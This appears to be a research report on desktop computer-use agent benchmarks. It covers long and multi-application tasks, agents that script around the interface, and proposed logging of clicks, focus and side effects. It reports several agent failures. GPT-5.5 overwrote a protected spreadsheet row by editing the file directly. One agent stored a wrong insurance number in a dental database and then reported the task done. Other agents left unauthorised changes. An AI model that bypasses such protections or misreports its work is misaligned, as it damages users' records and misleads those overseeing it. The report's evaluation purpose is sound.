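On OSWorld 2.0, success fell sharply as tasks got longer. In June 2026, XLANG Lab grouped the benchmark's tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison fully completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. Newer models have since doubled the best overall completion rate, so some may now complete tasks in the longest group.

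Strict scoring contributes to this fall. If an agent passed each checkpoint independently 95% of the time, it would fully complete 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints (about the average) and 6% of tasks with 54. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so the agents still got much of the work right.

The time a task takes a person only partly explains how hard it is for agents. XLANG Lab called a task hard if agents' average partial score on it was below 0.3. By that measure, 76.3% of the tasks that take a person over two hours were hard, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour.

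Long tasks don't always involve several applications. By the lab's count, 38 of the 108 tasks need only one application or website, often a specialist design or science program. The lab's main results break down completion by working time but not by number of applications, so they can't show whether these 38 tasks were easier.

*MCPWorld* (2025) supports the view that task length by itself affects success. The benchmark leaves multi-application tasks to future work, yet the success rate of an agent limited to the graphical interface fell by 54.85% as tasks required more steps in that interface.

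Agents can also lose track of their work within a single program. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another agent, which had to make several travel bookings, ended with five confirmed bookings that included a duplicate and omitted one it needed. In a task with four programs, errors like these could be wrongly blamed on switching between programs.

### Losing sight of the other window

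Switching applications may itself lower success, plausibly because the agent can no longer see the source application once it has moved to the destination. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) suggests this explanation for phones, where no screen-based agent it tested completed more than 11% of the cross-application tasks. Agents that used a command line did better, but the researchers had chosen the 45 tasks to suit the command line.

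The openJiuwen team tested how the number of screenshots a model sees affects its score on OSWorld's 93 multi-application tasks. Its harness normally keeps the last three screenshots in the model's context, so that an agent moving between two windows has a recent view of each. It also reminds the agent about its instructions, unsaved work and remaining steps. Without the reminders, the score fell from 89.5% to 82.9% when the model saw only the latest screenshot, and to 84.0% when it saw every screenshot so far.

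The team argues that an agent given one screenshot can't see the source window, while an agent given the full history has trouble picking out the current screen among outdated ones. That may be right, but both reduced versions also lacked the reminders, and losing those could account for most of the drop. No run kept three screenshots and removed only the reminders. The team ran this test only on multi-application tasks, so the same changes might hurt just as much on long tasks in a single program.

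### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the number of applications, researchers would need to build the same task in several versions. Suppose the agent has to copy expenses from receipts into a claim form:

1. The receipts and the form are two sheets in one workbook.
2. They are in two separate workbooks, open in two windows of the same spreadsheet program.
3. The receipts are in a mail program and the form is in the spreadsheet.

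All versions would contain the same amounts and misleading subtotals, and need the same minimum number of actions. The model, harness, step limit and scoring would also stay the same. A drop in success from the first version to the second would show the effect of switching windows, and a further drop in the third would show the effect of using a different program. To measure the effect of length separately, the researchers would make each version with three expenses and again with twelve.

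Researchers would also need to test each part separately. If an agent reads the receipts correctly 90% of the time, fills in the form correctly 80% of the time when given the amounts, and makes independent errors on the two parts, it should complete the combined task about 72% of the time. Only a result below 72% would suggest that transferring the amounts between applications causes additional failures.

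The sample would have to be much larger than those in most current benchmarks. Detecting a drop in success from 80% to 70% with the usual statistical standards takes roughly 290 tasks per version if the groups are independent, though fewer would probably be enough because the versions come in matched sets. WindowsWorld has only 40 single-application tasks.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) has already tested part of this design on phones. It keeps a task fixed and changes the application, and separately adds subgoals to tasks. In one example, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts but failed in another contacts app, where it entered the name and number but never saved them. Because changing the program can be enough to make an agent fail, the experiment should use programs that the agent already handles well.

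### What the existing results support

The OSWorld figures are the most useful for planning because they come from strong agents on everyday programs. They suggest that a capable agent will fail about twice as often on multi-application tasks as on other tasks. This estimate includes the effect of multi-application tasks being longer, so it holds whatever causes the extra failures. It may not hold for weaker models, whose success rates fell far more than those of most leading models on OSWorld-Pro's tasks with four or more applications.

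The results don't justify assuming that each additional program lowers success by a fixed amount. WindowsWorld's comparison of tasks of equal length makes it plausible that switching programs itself lowers success, but it is one comparison of unknown size on models that newer ones have overtaken. Testing an agent on two-hour jobs would reveal more about whether it can handle one that spans four programs than counting the programs would.

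## How scripts and shortcuts hide interface errors

Most desktop benchmarks check only the files and settings that a run leaves behind, so an agent can get full marks for a spreadsheet task by editing the file with a script instead of clicking cells. It then has no chance to misclick, and its score doesn't measure how well it clicks or handles window focus.

The quickest way around the graphical interface is often the terminal. To install a VS Code extension from a file, a person would open the extensions panel, find the right menu entry and pick the file. An agent can instead run one command, `code --install-extension`, followed by the file's name. For longer jobs, it can write a Python script, for example to resize a folder of pictures. A script can also edit office documents directly, because modern spreadsheet and presentation files are compressed bundles of structured text. In a browser,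 a script can use programming interfaces to read a page's elements and fill in its fields without moving the pointer.

Some harnesses give the agent a separate channel for running code. An agent without one may still be able to open a terminal window and type its script there, which requires the right window focus only once. Epoch AI found such a case when it reviewed OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4 had no tool for running code, but it installed the Python libraries openpyxl and pandas for a task that involved collecting contact details from documents into a table. Epoch AI didn't count how often this happened.

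### One spreadsheet task done both ways

In another task from Epoch AI's review, the agent has to fill every blank cell between B1 and E30 with the value from the cell above. The spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice. If B4 contains "North" and B5, B6 and B7 are blank, the agent can fill the gap by hand by dragging from B4 to B7 and pressing Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell of the selection into the cells below. It repeats this for every gap in the four columns, then presses Ctrl+S and responds to any prompt about the file format.

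If the sheet has ten gaps, the agent has to hit 20 cells, one at each end of every drag. With a hit rate of 98% and no corrections, it would hit all 20 only 67% of the time.

A script needs no mouse at all. If the file is called sales.xlsx, this one is enough:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in sheet["B2:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
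        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column).value
book.save("sales.xlsx")
```

The script works down the sheet row by row, so "North" passes from B4 to B5, then to B6 and B7. It avoids several click and focus errors:

| Error when working by hand | What happens | Why the script avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| The drag starts too high, at B3 | The value in B3 replaces "North" and fills the gap | It finds cells by row and column |
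| The drag ends too low, at B8 | "North" replaces the value in B8 | It changes only empty cells |
| The sheet scrolls after the screenshot | The agent selects the wrong rows | It doesn't use screen positions |
| Chrome has focus when the agent presses Ctrl+D | Chrome bookmarks a page and the gap stays empty | It doesn't use shortcuts |
| A dialog has focus when the agent presses Ctrl+S | The workbook stays unsaved | It saves the file itself |

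OSWorld gives an agent the same score whether it uses the interface or a script, as long as the right values end up in the file. An agent that makes a dragging error, undoes it and then switches to Python can also pass, so a full score can hide misclicks the agent made.

The script reads the file on disk, so it misses any unsaved changes in the open window. That window keeps showing the old version, and saving from it later can overwrite the script's work. The script also copies formulas unchanged, whereas Ctrl+D adjusts them to their new row, turning =C4*2 into =C5*2.

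### How much of OSWorld agents can script

For Epoch AI's review, one person sorted all 361 tasks and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some were designed that way, such as one in which the user asks for help closing a frozen word processor from the command line. Another 30% or so are expected to be done through the graphical interface, but commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking. Many of these are spreadsheet tasks. The agent may still have to look at the screen, for instance to see which file is open.

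With this many scriptable tasks, two agents with the same score can differ widely in how well they operate programs. Suppose that both complete 80% of OSWorld. One does equally well on every kind of task. The other completes 95% of the tasks it can largely script, which make up 45% of the benchmark, but only about 68% of the rest.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the scoring script also requires noon as the time on both days. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The scoring script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that clicks the wrong part of the zoom bar and ends at an unreadable 10% still passes. This careless scoring hides the misclick even though the agent used no script.

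The review covers a version of OSWorld from after the July 2025 repairs. The review is undated, but it puts the best score at almost 70%, which fits October or November 2025 on Yutori's leaderboard. By then, XLANG Lab had changed the instructions for about another 10% of the tasks. The July repairs had apparently already improved the blank-cell task. XLANG Lab had listed "fill all blank cells" as an unclear instruction, and the version Epoch AI quotes specifies the range.

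There have been some corrections since. Exceeds AI, which summarises programmers' work, lists a repair to a VS Code check in April 2026 and changes to the presentation and spreadsheet checks around the same time. It doesn't link these changes to Epoch AI's findings, so they don't show how many of the serious errors remain. XLANG Lab corrects OSWorld 2.0 by issuing new releases and leaves earlier ones unchanged.

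### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked

In OSWorld 2.0, models can choose between scripts and the graphical interface. According to XLANG Lab's analysis of the runs, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such programmatic work and 37% on graphical work.

The lab also gave each run a single label for its main approach. It labeled 71.3% of GPT-5.5's runs programmatic and 4.6% graphical. For Opus 4.7, it labeled 13.9% programmatic, 26.9% graphical and 47.2% a mixture of the two.

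Opus 4.7 had trouble reading the screen or locating controls in 46.3% of its runs, compared with 20.4% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had far fewer chances to make such errors, because it worked with the interface as a person would in only 26.9% of its runs, compared with 80.6% for Opus 4.7. Its lower error rate therefore doesn't show that it is better at reading the screen or locating controls.

An agent that writes a script may still have to find the right place on the screen. In one task, the user is afraid of spiders and wants black boxes over every spider in a video of a computer game. The agent looked at sample frames, estimated where the spiders were and wrote a script that drew 14 boxes at set times. About 8.5 seconds in, the spider was on the left and the box was on the right, which is a grounding error even though the agent didn't click anything. The agent received 69% of the credit.

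Scripts can also do damage that the application might have prevented, as when GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in the purchase-order workbook. A spreadsheet program can refuse to change locked cells, but a script that edits the file directly skips that check.

In other cases the result looks right but is less useful. One task required an animated slide made with the presentation program's own objects and effects. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and identified the right effects, but produced a series of finished pictures instead. A user who wanted to change the slide later would have no objects to edit.

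These examples don't show whether scripting raised or lowered the two models' scores overall. XLANG Lab analysed one run per model and task, and the models differ in ability as well as in style.

### Does scripting count as using a computer?

Some consider scripting a legitimate skill, because users want a finished spreadsheet and don't care how the agent filled it. Epoch AI regards the terminal as part of using a computer and considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a broad test. XLANG Lab took a similar view when it repaired OSWorld. It had marked the task of changing the VS Code background as impossible with the built-in options. When agents did this by installing an extension, the lab accepted it as a valid solution it hadn't foreseen.

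By contrast, Steelman Labs' July 2026 essay *Computer use is far from solved* argues that agents "mostly avoid the interface" and that their methods don't carry over to software that people can operate only by hand. Bypassing the interface can also have side effects, because developers didn't design the software for it. Steelman Labs has an interest in the question, since it builds agents that work from what is on the screen.

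According to the essay, agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks instead of solving them as intended. XLANG Lab itself found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs, but it counted only behaviour it considered unsafe. If ordinary scripts also count, the essay's claim fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7.

Steelman Labs also argues that clicking would be cheaper than the complicated workarounds that agents invent. The OSWorld 2.0 results don't support this so far. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could both send several actions at once, their partial scores were almost equal, but GPT-5.5, which scripted far more, cost about $25.50 per task, compared with about $33.60 for Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%, and their costs may differ for other reasons. The company's argument is also about an agent that can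 click as easily as a person, which neither model can do.

Steelman Labs' best evidence is WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reactions and mouse control. People complete over 95% of them. Steelman Labs reports that models lag far behind but gives no figure for them.

The essay's claim that larger models and more tokens are a dead end is less convincing. According to Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled since the result the essay cites. That improvement could have come from better scripting, better clicking or neither, so it doesn't show whether agents have become better at operating software through the graphical interface.

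### The same tasks with and without tools

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same models on the same tasks with and without tools that bypass the interface. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds 158 such tools to OSWorld. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. One lets an agent copy a spreadsheet column in a single call. At every step, the agent chooses between a tool and an ordinary mouse or keyboard action.

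Two reviewers judged each tool, and the team identified 250 tasks that the tools could make substantially faster. The other 111 tasks had no such tool. The table shows average success rates over three runs, with a limit of 50 steps. Agent S2.5 is a harness that combines OpenAI's o3 with a separate model for locating controls.

| Agent | 250 tasks with helpful tools: interface only | With tools | 111 other tasks: interface only | With tools |
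|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 46.9% | 49.4% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.2% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 37.0% | 38.0% | 43.8% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 31.2% | 36.1% | 40.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.3% | 11.7% | 17.7% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| o3 | 10.7% | 28.9% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

Tools nearly doubled o3's overall score, from 12.8% to 25.2%, but o3 did no better with them on the 111 other tasks. Someone who saw only the higher score might conclude that o3 had become much better at operating a desktop. The result supports Steelman Labs' point about software that agents can't script.

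Without a second model to locate controls, o3 seems to have gained so much from tools largely because they reduced its need to find and click controls on screen. In Agent S2.5, where a second model locates the controls, o3 completed 47.1% of all the tasks without tools, and adding tools raised the score by only 2.4 points. However, the Agent S2.5 harness also differs in other ways.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. Without tools, it failed to select the column. With tools, it created the sheet, copied the data and switched to the new sheet to check the result.

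Tools can also change how models compare. Using only the interface, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 performed almost equally, completing 13.9%, 13.3% and 12.8% of all tasks. With tools, Gemini and o3 were more than ten points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL. These results support Jia and colleagues' view that it is inherently unfair to compare agents that have tools with agents tested only on the interface.

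The same results also support the case for scripting. Six of the seven agents did better on the 250 tasks when they had tools, and o3's average number of steps fell from 44.8 to 32.1. But the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar software, because 72 of the candidate tools came from code that o3 had written to solve OSWorld's own tasks. Reviewers removed tools that were too specific, but the rest may still suit these tasks unusually well.

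Jia and colleagues also conclude that models use tools too rarely, because the best score on their measure of tool use was only 36.3%. But the measure counts a correct choice about using tools only if the agent completed the task, so it can't exceed the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best score, completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it chose correctly in about 84% of the tasks it completed.

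The models in this experiment are from 2025, and newer ones depend less on a special channel for code. When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, agents with such a channel scored considerably higher than those without. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on Yutori's leaderboard without the channel, second to an agent that had it and scored 90.2%. Fable 5 may still have typed scripts into a terminal.

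A code channel may still help. Four harnesses on the leaderboard ran Claude Opus 4.5 once per task with up to 100 steps. UiPath's, which has no code channel, scored 67.1%. The three with a code channel scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the code channel alone.

Desktop tools, like numbered elements in a browser, let the agent avoid most pointing. A model that can't click reliably could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still fail in a program that it has to operate by mouse.

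## Evaluation rules for clicks, focus and work across applications

Suppose an agent has to copy a meeting date from an email into agenda.odt, but another open document, contract.odt, covers all but a narrow strip of it. The agent aims at the strip but clicks on the contract and types "14 May, 10:00" into it. The next screenshot shows the date in the middle of a clause, so the agent presses Ctrl+Z until the date disappears. Its second click misses both documents. Its third brings the agenda to the front, and the agent enters the date and saves.

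Final-state scoring gives this run full marks, because the date is in agenda.odt. A stricter script that also compares contract.odt with the original would find no difference, because the agent never saved it. But if the agent hadn't noticed the date, or if the word processor had saved automatically, the user could have ended up with a damaged contract.

Agents often make errors during runs that succeed, at least on phones. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraceBench, which tests agents on 169 tasks in ten mobile apps. Across 3,718 runs by eleven models, 51.24% of the successful runs contained a loop or a departure from the task's known routes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering from such departures. A departure can be harmless, such as opening the wrong menu, so the figure doesn't measure how many successful runs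 were dangerous.

### Checking for unwanted changes

Some benchmarks already check for damage as well as the requested result. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in dental, clinical and accounting software. Each task specifies which changes are allowed and which are forbidden, and the benchmark compares the relevant files, database rows and windows before and after a run.

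A run is valid if it leaves an acceptable state, whether or not the agent finished the task. The table shows the number of runs of each kind when experts wrote the instructions.

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
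| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In one invalid success, the agent added a patient to a dental database and reported that it had finished, but it had stored the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. GPT-5.4 made no invalid changes, but it completed only one task, so a safety figure would be misleading without a completion figure.

Reintjes and colleagues call all the invalid runs unsafe side effects. That is too broad, because the category includes wrong answers to lookup questions, which needn't change any records. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, so small differences could be due to chance.

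Estimates of how often agents make unwanted changes vary with the task. In the office-style workflows of *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 12.8% of successful runs had unauthorised side effects. The rate was about twice as high in tasks that crossed tools or depended on earlier state. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found unrequested changes to be rare, but each of its tasks stays on one platform. It names AppWorld and AutomationBench as benchmarks that already check for unwanted changes.

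Desktop benchmarks should adopt the same check, but task authors can't list every possible side effect in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a separate review of the whole run for side effects. The agent undid the contract error before the final check, so the error can be found only in a record of the run.

### Recording what each click hits

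A log of mouse commands records a click's coordinates but not what was under the pointer. Under the rule proposed here, the harness would query the operating system's accessibility interface immediately before each click to identify the control at that point. It would save the control's name, type, size and window. For programs that don't list their controls properly, it would also save a small crop of the screen. The timing matters because the screen may have changed since the last screenshot, and the click itself may close the control.

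The log also needs to record which control the agent meant to click. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classifies a failure as a grounding error if the agent names the right button but clicks outside it, but not if it chose the wrong button from the start. A harness could apply this rule automatically by requiring the agent to name its target with every click.

With both pieces of information, an evaluator could sort clicks into four proposed classes:

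| Class | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The click landed on the intended control | The agent opens the right message |
| Harmless miss | The click landed elsewhere and changed nothing | The agent clicks an empty part of the desktop |
| Wrong control | The click landed on another control, with no lasting damage | The agent opens the wrong menu and closes it |
| Harmful | The click caused a forbidden change that the agent didn't or couldn't undo | The agent sends a payment |

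A click that fits two classes would go into the more serious one. If an agent chooses "Pay now" by mistake and clicks it accurately, the click would count as harmful. The log should record a click's accuracy and its consequence in separate fields, because better grounding can correct only the accuracy.

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong clicks by where they land. It separates clicks on another interface element from clicks on the background, and near misses from far ones. A near miss lands inside a rectangle three times as wide and three times as high as the target. Across ten models and five sets of screenshots, between 74% and 88% of wrong clicks hit another element. Random clicks on the same screens would typically have done so 23% to 39% of the time.

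Most misses, then, land on something that might respond to a click. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When at least two models missed a target, two or more chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. Benchmark authors could use these shared mistakes to find the wrong controls that models choose most often and check what each one does.

However, the models in this study only predicted where to click, and the clicks were never carried out. Some misses may have landed on elements that do nothing when clicked, so the figures don't show how often a miss causes harm.

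Evaluators should also report misses by target size, screen resolution and display scaling. Some benchmarks already test at several resolutions, including *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), which has 226 tasks. The breakdown by target size and scaling is a proposal. It would show whether an agent misses small icons at every setting, which suggests poor aim, or misses large buttons only at 150% scaling, which suggests a fault in the harness.

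These breakdowns need a lot of data. An evaluator needs about 1,140 clicks in each group to distinguish a 2% miss rate from a 4% one by the usual statistical standards, even if the clicks are independent. Clicks within a run aren't independent, because an agent may miss the same button repeatedly, so the counts should come from many runs and different tasks.

### Recording where keystrokes go

The proposed log records the active window and the focused control at every keystroke rather than once per typing command, because another window can take the focus partway through the text. For passwords, the log should record only the number of characters.

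An evaluator could measure the share of typed characters that went to the wrong place. Shortcuts need a separate count, because a single Ctrl+V in the wrong window can do more damage than a typed sentence. The evaluator should also report how many steps passed before the agent noticed the error and whether it removed all the misplaced text.

A reviewer can't tell from the log whether an action was a mistake or a deliberate choice, such as typing notes into a text editor. The simplest solution is for the agent to name its intended destination, as the openJiuwen harness already allows. Otherwise, the reviewer has to infer it from the task and the agent's reasoning.

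WindowsWorld has part of what this would require. To build its tasks, Li and colleagues gave a language model instructions that included sample checks such as `window_active` and `clipboard_contains`. These checks describe a single moment, so in the contract example, a test of the active window would pass when the agent saves agenda.odt but would not detect the earlier typing.

AgentHijack and OSWorld-Noisy already disturb agents' windows, but they report success rates and not misdirected keystrokes. A better test would run each task four times from the same starting state: undisturbed, with a modal dialog, with an overlapping window and with the program minimised. The dialogs should be real windows that can take the focus, unlike AgentHijack's pop-ups.

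The disturbance should begin just before a particular event, such as the agent's first typing command. If it begins at a fixed step, an agent that sends several actions per step may already have finished typing. The disturbed runs also need a few extra steps, so that a lower success rate doesn't only reflect the steps used to restore a window.

### Checking a transfer between applications

Four checks can show where a transfer of information between programs went wrong. Final-state scripts often perform the second check, and LegacyWorld's before-and-after comparison covers much of the third and fourth. Using all four on every transfer is a proposal.

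| Check | How to test it | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the right value | Change the correct value and the misleading ones in every run | A subtotal taken for the total |
| The value arrived intact | Compare both the value and its type | A number stored as text |
| The agent saved it | Close the program and read the file from disk | A correct value only on the screen |
| The source is unchanged | Compare its contents before and after | Data pasted back into the source |

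Changing the receipt's room charge, tax and total for each run helps explain wrong answers. An agent that enters the room charge has evidently read the wrong line, while one that enters a number not on the receipt may have misread a value or altered it while transferring it. New values also stop an agent from reusing an answer it saw in training.

The last check should compare contents, not every byte of the file. Opening an email marks it as read, and saving a spreadsheet can update its date, but neither harms the user. Evaluators should also report the first check that failed, because an agent that never read the right value will usually fail the second check too.

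Bu and colleagues sorted agents' mistakes into categories that include working on the wrong file or cell range, failing to save and forgetting to paste copied data.

A source can also change for legitimate reasons while the agent is working. *EnvOS* (2026) tests this by changing the location of a clinic booking and the policy limit of an insurance claim after the agent has received the old value. In its main comparisons, the record changes in every run, and only the information on the final review screen differs. A benchmark that uses such changes needs to log who made each one, or the fourth check will wrongly attribute the benchmark's own update to the agent.

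### WindowsWorld's checkpoint score

Checkpoint scores already give credit for partial progress. In WindowsWorld, a vision model answers yes or no for each intermediate goal, and the score is the average of its answers:

S_int = (1/|C|) Σ J(τ, c_k)

Here C is the set of checkpoints, τ is the record of the run, and J is 1 if the judge decides that the agent reached checkpoint c_k and 0 if not. The task of cropping a logo and emailing it has four checkpoints. An agent that opens the picture, crops it and saves it but never attaches it gets 3/4. A separate yes-or-no judgment of the end state gives the final score, which here would be 0.

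An agent's checkpoint score can be much higher than its final score. Gemini 3 Flash, with screenshots and the accessibility tree, averaged 50.3% on checkpoints but completed only 20.4% of the tasks. On the hardest feasible tasks, checkpoint scores ranged from 2% to 39%, while most models completed less than 15%. The checkpoint score can therefore distinguish between weak agents whose final scores are similar.

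To test the judge, Li and colleagues had two people grade 100 of the tasks, which included 518 checkpoints. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.91 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final scores. Agreement on individual decisions was strong, with a kappa of 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for the end state.

The judge's remaining errors matter for a test of window focus. It accepted some failed actions because another window hid the failure, and it rejected some goals that the agent had reached because the agent had then minimised or switched the window. High average agreement doesn't show that the judge is reliable in these situations. Qwen3-VL-Plus was also both the judge and one of the agents under test.

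A checkpoint score measures progress and doesn't count mistakes. In the contract example, the checkpoints might be opening the email, opening the agenda, entering the date and saving. The agent reached all four, so it would score 1.0, and neither this score nor the final-state score would show its error.

### OSWorld-Pro's judge

OSWorld-Pro gives more detailed judgments because its judge labels every step. The judge model receives the whole run in one request, which can contain hundreds of screenshots. A semi-transparent mark shows where each click landed, since both people and models find bare coordinates hard to interpret. Other benchmarks could add the same simple mark.

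Wang and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with those of the judge and of a human reviewer who labelled the runs independently. The first row below gives the share of subgoals whose completion was judged correctly. The other rows give F1 scores for individual steps, as percentages.

| Judgment | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the subgoal by the end? | 94.1 | 95.6 |
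| Did this step complete it? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did this step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is nearly as good as a person at deciding whether a subgoal is complete, but much worse at deciding whether it was possible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. This weakness doesn't affect the benchmark's completion scores, which use human judgments of feasibility.

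A judge that is 94.1% accurate on each subgoal can still misjudge whole tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the agent achieved every feasible subgoal. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right only 58% of the time, compared with 67% for the human reviewer. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, so both figures may be too low. Still, a difference of one or two points between agents on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

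The judge is better suited to counting completed subgoals than to detecting misclicks, since a step without progress isn't necessarily a misclick. The judge can only infer clicks and focus from pictures, whereas logs would record them directly.

### Can a model tell what changed between screenshots?

Desktop-Delta Bench tests that kind of inference directly. Pillai and colleagues describe the state of a desktop as s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t), where the parts are, in order, what is visible, hidden application state, saved files, running programs and the context of the task. Hidden state includes the focus, the clipboard and unsaved changes. A screenshot is a rendering of the state, o_t = R(s_t), and two different states can look almost identical. For example, a saved document may differ on screen from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar.

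The team recorded people doing office work in about 15 Linux applications, capturing the screen ten times a second together with every mouse and keyboard event. Reviewers then removed ambiguous examples and kept 2,013 of 3,209. The benchmark has two kinds of question:

- In 463 questions, the model has to put three shuffled screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it without having been told that it might be there.
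- In 1,550 questions, the model sees the screen shortly before and after one action. It has to say whether the action was a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and give details such as the position or the exact keys.

The best of the eight models tested correctly ordered 65.1% of the sets without an unrelated screenshot and 65.7% of those with one. Random answers would be right about 8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the unrelated screenshot in up to 97.1% of cases, but in that setting it got the complete answer right only 51.4% of the time. Giving models the task instruction improved their detection of unrelated screenshots by an average of 6.9 points but slightly reduced their accuracy at ordering the others.

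Models recognised key commands much less reliably than clicks, with a best F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.96. When the action was a key command, the best model named the exact keys only 46.4% of the time. The best result for typed text, which is usually visible afterwards, was 84.4%.

These results strongly support logging keystrokes instead of asking a model to reconstruct them. They may overstate how well models can do this, because the reviewers had removed ambiguous cases and each question allowed up to three retries, with the best result kept. Judging is easier when the judge also receives the agent's commands, but the commands don't show which window had focus.

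Desktop-Delta Bench's measure of click error isn't suitable for counting misclicks either. It divides the distance between the predicted and actual click by the screen's diagonal. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, an error of 1% is about 22 pixels, which is enough to miss a 16-pixel icon but not a large button. The team says the benchmark doesn't score pure grounding.

### Repeated actions and short-lived targets

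Dong and colleagues propose an automatic scan that could find one common problem without a judge. It would flag runs in which the agent repeats an action while consecutive screenshots stay the same, such as the run in which the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. They haven't tested the scan against human labels, and they warn that it could flag an agent that is reasonably waiting for a page to load.

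On a desktop, the scan would need more than screenshots. Copying text changes the clipboard but often nothing on the screen, and a ticking clock changes the screen even when the action did nothing. Comparing the focus, clipboard and open documents as well would prevent many of the resulting errors. The scan should flag runs for review, not lower their scores automatically.

Dong and colleagues also propose a measure called critical-window slack, for controls that are available only briefly:

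S_win = (R − r + 1)/R

R is the number of chances the agent has to look at the screen and act while the control is available, and r is the chance on which it takes the right action. An agent that misses every chance scores 0. Suppose a mail program offers an "Undo send" button for five chances. An agent that clicks it on the second gets (5 − 2 + 1)/5 = 0.8, and one that waits until the fifth gets 0.2, although both recall the email.

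The measure counts chances instead of seconds, so a faster computer doesn't raise the score. But if the benchmark pauses the screen while the model thinks, a model that takes a minute can score as high as one that takes a second. For real pop-ups and notifications, evaluators also need to report how often the agent misses the deadline in actual time, as the team recommends.

### Allowing for different routes

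Rules about process could penalize an agent for taking a valid route that the benchmark's designers didn't expect, such as using a menu instead of a shortcut or a script instead of the mouse. This objection is serious because final-state checks already reject some correct work, and a list of required steps would add more ways to reject it.

WindowsWorld tries to avoid the problem by describing states, such as "the target file is open", rather than particular clicks. But two of the four checkpoints in the logo task require the filename logo_cropped.png, which doesn't appear in the instruction. An agent that chose another name could do everything the user asked and still lose half of its checkpoint score.

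In GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues map the screens of each app and the actions that lead from one to another, then mark several valid routes to the goal. A model uses video to label each step as on a route, making no progress, departing from the route or recovering. This is more flexible than a single reference answer, but a valid route that nobody mapped could still count as a departure.

The better solution is to keep the outcome as the main score and report errors beside it. Dong and colleagues also recommend keeping the success rate as the main score, with a diagnosis for each failure. An agent that reaches the goal by an unusual route then keeps its full score. The error counts would include only clicks and keystrokes that missed their intended target, not steps that differed from a reference solution.

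There are two exceptions. If the instruction specifies a method, such as using VS Code's built-in formatting tool, using that method is part of the task. If the agent leaves a forbidden change behind, the run should fail even if the requested file is correct, because the damage is part of the outcome.

An agent that solves the task with a script should get full credit, but the evaluator should record "no clicks" rather than "no misclicks". Otherwise, an agent that avoids the interface will appear to click most accurately.

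### A paired test of transfer

These measures would make it possible to test transfer directly. Each task would have a browser version and a desktop version, with the same goal, documents and correct answer. In the meeting date task, the email, agenda and contract would be open as web pages in the browser version, and in a mail program and a word processor in the desktop version.

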